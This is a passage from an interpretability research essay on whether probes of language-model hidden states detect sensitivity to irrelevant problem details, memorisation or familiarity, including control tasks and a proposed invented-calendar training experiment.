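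Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) made a similar comparison for a shortcut in physics in *Confidence Without Cause*. In one problem, the model has to give the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s across a laboratory. The prompt also includes the area of the floor, which is irrelevant. Qwen2.5-7B gave the correct answer, 36 J, whether the area was 10, 20, 40 or 80 m². But the log-probability it assigned to that answer was 1.03 lower at 80 m² than at 10 m², so the probability was about 36% as high.

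The researchers built 155 sets of four such prompts and used algebra software to prove that the changed detail could not affect the answer. They called a model sensitive to a set if the log-probability of the answer dropped by at least 0.5. Qwen2.5-7B was sensitive to 70 of 140 sets. Llama-3.1-8B was sensitive to 32, including 25 of Qwen's 70. Both models received the same wording, so wording alone cannot determine sensitivity, but differences in their training texts might explain why their results differed.

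They then tried to predict Qwen's sensitivity before it answered:

| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe trained to predict correct answers | 0.766 |
| Probe trained to predict sensitivity | 0.760 |
| Entropy of the next-token probabilities | 0.727 |
| Words of the prompt | 0.651 |

The probe for sensitivity clearly outperformed a baseline built from the words of the prompt, but this baseline is weak. It treats each number as a word, so it cannot detect that an irrelevant torque of 6.9 N·m is close to the correct answer of 6.928 N·m. In that problem, the log-probability fell by 10.03. The baseline also includes no estimate of how common each kind of problem is in training text.

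Entropy is a harder test, and the difference of 0.033 between it and the probe could easily be due to chance (95% interval −0.074 to 0.141). Entropy also did about as well as circuit overlap, or better, in de Varda and colleagues' arithmetic study. Similar performance by entropy and the probe suggests only that a probe in the middle of the network may detect much the same information as the output contains. It doesn't favour familiarity, because entropy, like perplexity, comes from the hidden states.

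Another concern is that the sensitivity probe and the correctness probe may both simply detect hard problems. When Mishra and colleagues removed the part of the sensitivity score that the correctness probe could explain, the AUROC fell only to 0.738, so difficulty as measured by the correctness probe is not the main explanation.

An intervention gave better evidence about the cause. On 20 sets with strong effects, switching off four attention heads in one layer removed nearly all of the sensitivity, while random changes of the same size removed about 2%. Adding the direction found by the probe to the hidden states was less effective, making Qwen sensitive on only 37% of the problems where it had been stable. The heads are part of a circuit, and the probed direction seems to capture only part of their effect.

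### What a probe score has to beat

Mishra and colleagues also tested their probe on areas of physics it had not been trained on. The AUROC was 0.750, almost as high as before. But when they retrained the probe on shuffled labels, it scored at least that high about 37% of the time (p = 0.368). A hidden state contains thousands of numbers, so with only 135 sets of problems, a probe can find a pattern by chance.

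Shuffled labels are less useful for detecting a probe that memorises words. A probe trained to identify parts of speech could learn a separate label for each common word without finding anything general in the hidden states. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to detect this. A control task gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so a probe can do well only by learning the words one by one. If the probe does nearly as well on the control task as on the real one, its score on the real task is weak evidence of how the model represents parts of speech.

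A probe can pass both tests and still detect a real difference that is irrelevant to the question. Rupa and Andy (2026) controlled for this in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, which examined whether hidden states carry a general sign that a model has memorised a passage. Pythia-70M, for instance, can recite the opening of a common software licence, "Permission is hereby granted". They wrote a version in the same style that the model had not memorised, beginning "Permission is explicitly denied". A probe can separate these two passages perfectly by their words, so Rupa and Andy trained the probe on several such pairs and tested it on a pair it had not seen.

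They then repeated the procedure with two paraphrases of each passage, neither of which the model had memorised. A probe that finds only signs of memorisation should be reduced to guessing here, at an accuracy of 0.5. In the middle layers it reached about 0.7 for GPT-2 Medium and 0.8 for Mistral-7B. Shuffled labels gave about 0.5, so a study that relied on them alone would have attributed all of this extra accuracy to memorisation. Rupa and Andy therefore subtract it:

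gap = accuracy (memorised or paraphrase) − accuracy (first or second paraphrase).

Averaged over layers, the gap was 0.35 for Pythia-70M, 0.19 for GPT-2 Medium and 0.30 for Mistral-7B. These figures overstate memorisation, because an untrained copy of Pythia-70M with random weights still had an average gap of 0.19, compared with 0.32 for the trained model on the same passages. The two models differed more clearly in how the gap changed across layers. In the untrained model it was largest in the first layer and disappeared by the last, while in the trained model it peaked at 0.64 in the fourth.

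That peak is good evidence that familiarity leaves a trace in the hidden states, but the trace may have little to do with how the model recites the passages. When Rupa and Andy removed the probe's direction from the fourth layer, the gap there fell from 0.64 to 0.16, but the model still gave each token of the memorised text at least 89% of its previous probability on average.

A probe trained to predict correct answers could detect a trace of this kind, which would make geometry appear to predict success better than familiarity does. Researchers could test for this in Kazei's experiment with a version of Rupa and Andy's control. They would take only questions that Llama answers correctly and check whether the correctness probe scores those about famous subjects higher than those about obscure ones. If it does, part of the probe's success comes from detecting familiarity.

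### Varying exposure and geometry separately

None of these studies changes exposure while holding geometry fixed in a language model, or the reverse. Results from Karkada and colleagues suggest a way to do both. Researchers could invent a calendar with twelve made-up month names and add text about it to the training data of small language models. Only some of the models would get text that states the answers to the test questions, such as which month comes three months after another.

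The geometry would depend on the rest of the text. In one version, words for weather, crops and festivals would follow the order of the invented calendar. This should lead the model to represent the months in a circle, even if no two months ever appear together. In the other version, each month would appear with an arbitrary set of these words. Every month name and seasonal word would appear equally often in both versions. All the models would learn the form of the question from the ordinary calendar.

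| Text states the answer | Seasonal words follow the calendar | If only exposure matters | If only geometry matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Yes | No | Succeeds | Fails |
| No | Yes | Fails | Succeeds |
| No | No | Fails | Fails |

The two middle rows separate the accounts. The researchers would have to use probes to confirm that the circle had formed only where they intended, because stated answers also place months near each other in the text and could produce a circle on their own. They would also need to scramble the circle in the trained models to check that the models use it, since a model might instead succeed by recalling the seasonal words and working out the order from them. Someone who counts the seasonal words as exposure could still attribute success in the third row to familiarity, but would have to give up the narrower claim that success depends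 on having seen the answer.

Zeng and Wang trained the geometry directly, which avoids changing the text, but their labels may also have taught the models the task.

A test that needs less compute could use the ten Pythia runs at each size from van der Wal and colleagues, because the final counts for each fact are the same in every run. Researchers could fit linear maps like those of Merullo and colleagues to each relation in each run, then check whether runs with a higher causality score for a relation also answer more of its questions correctly, after controlling for each run's overall performance. Exposure counts could not explain such a difference, though some other consequence of the random seed might. All of these models are smaller than OLMo-1B, which already needed about 4,000 co-occurrences per pair, so only the most common relations may have maps worth comparing.
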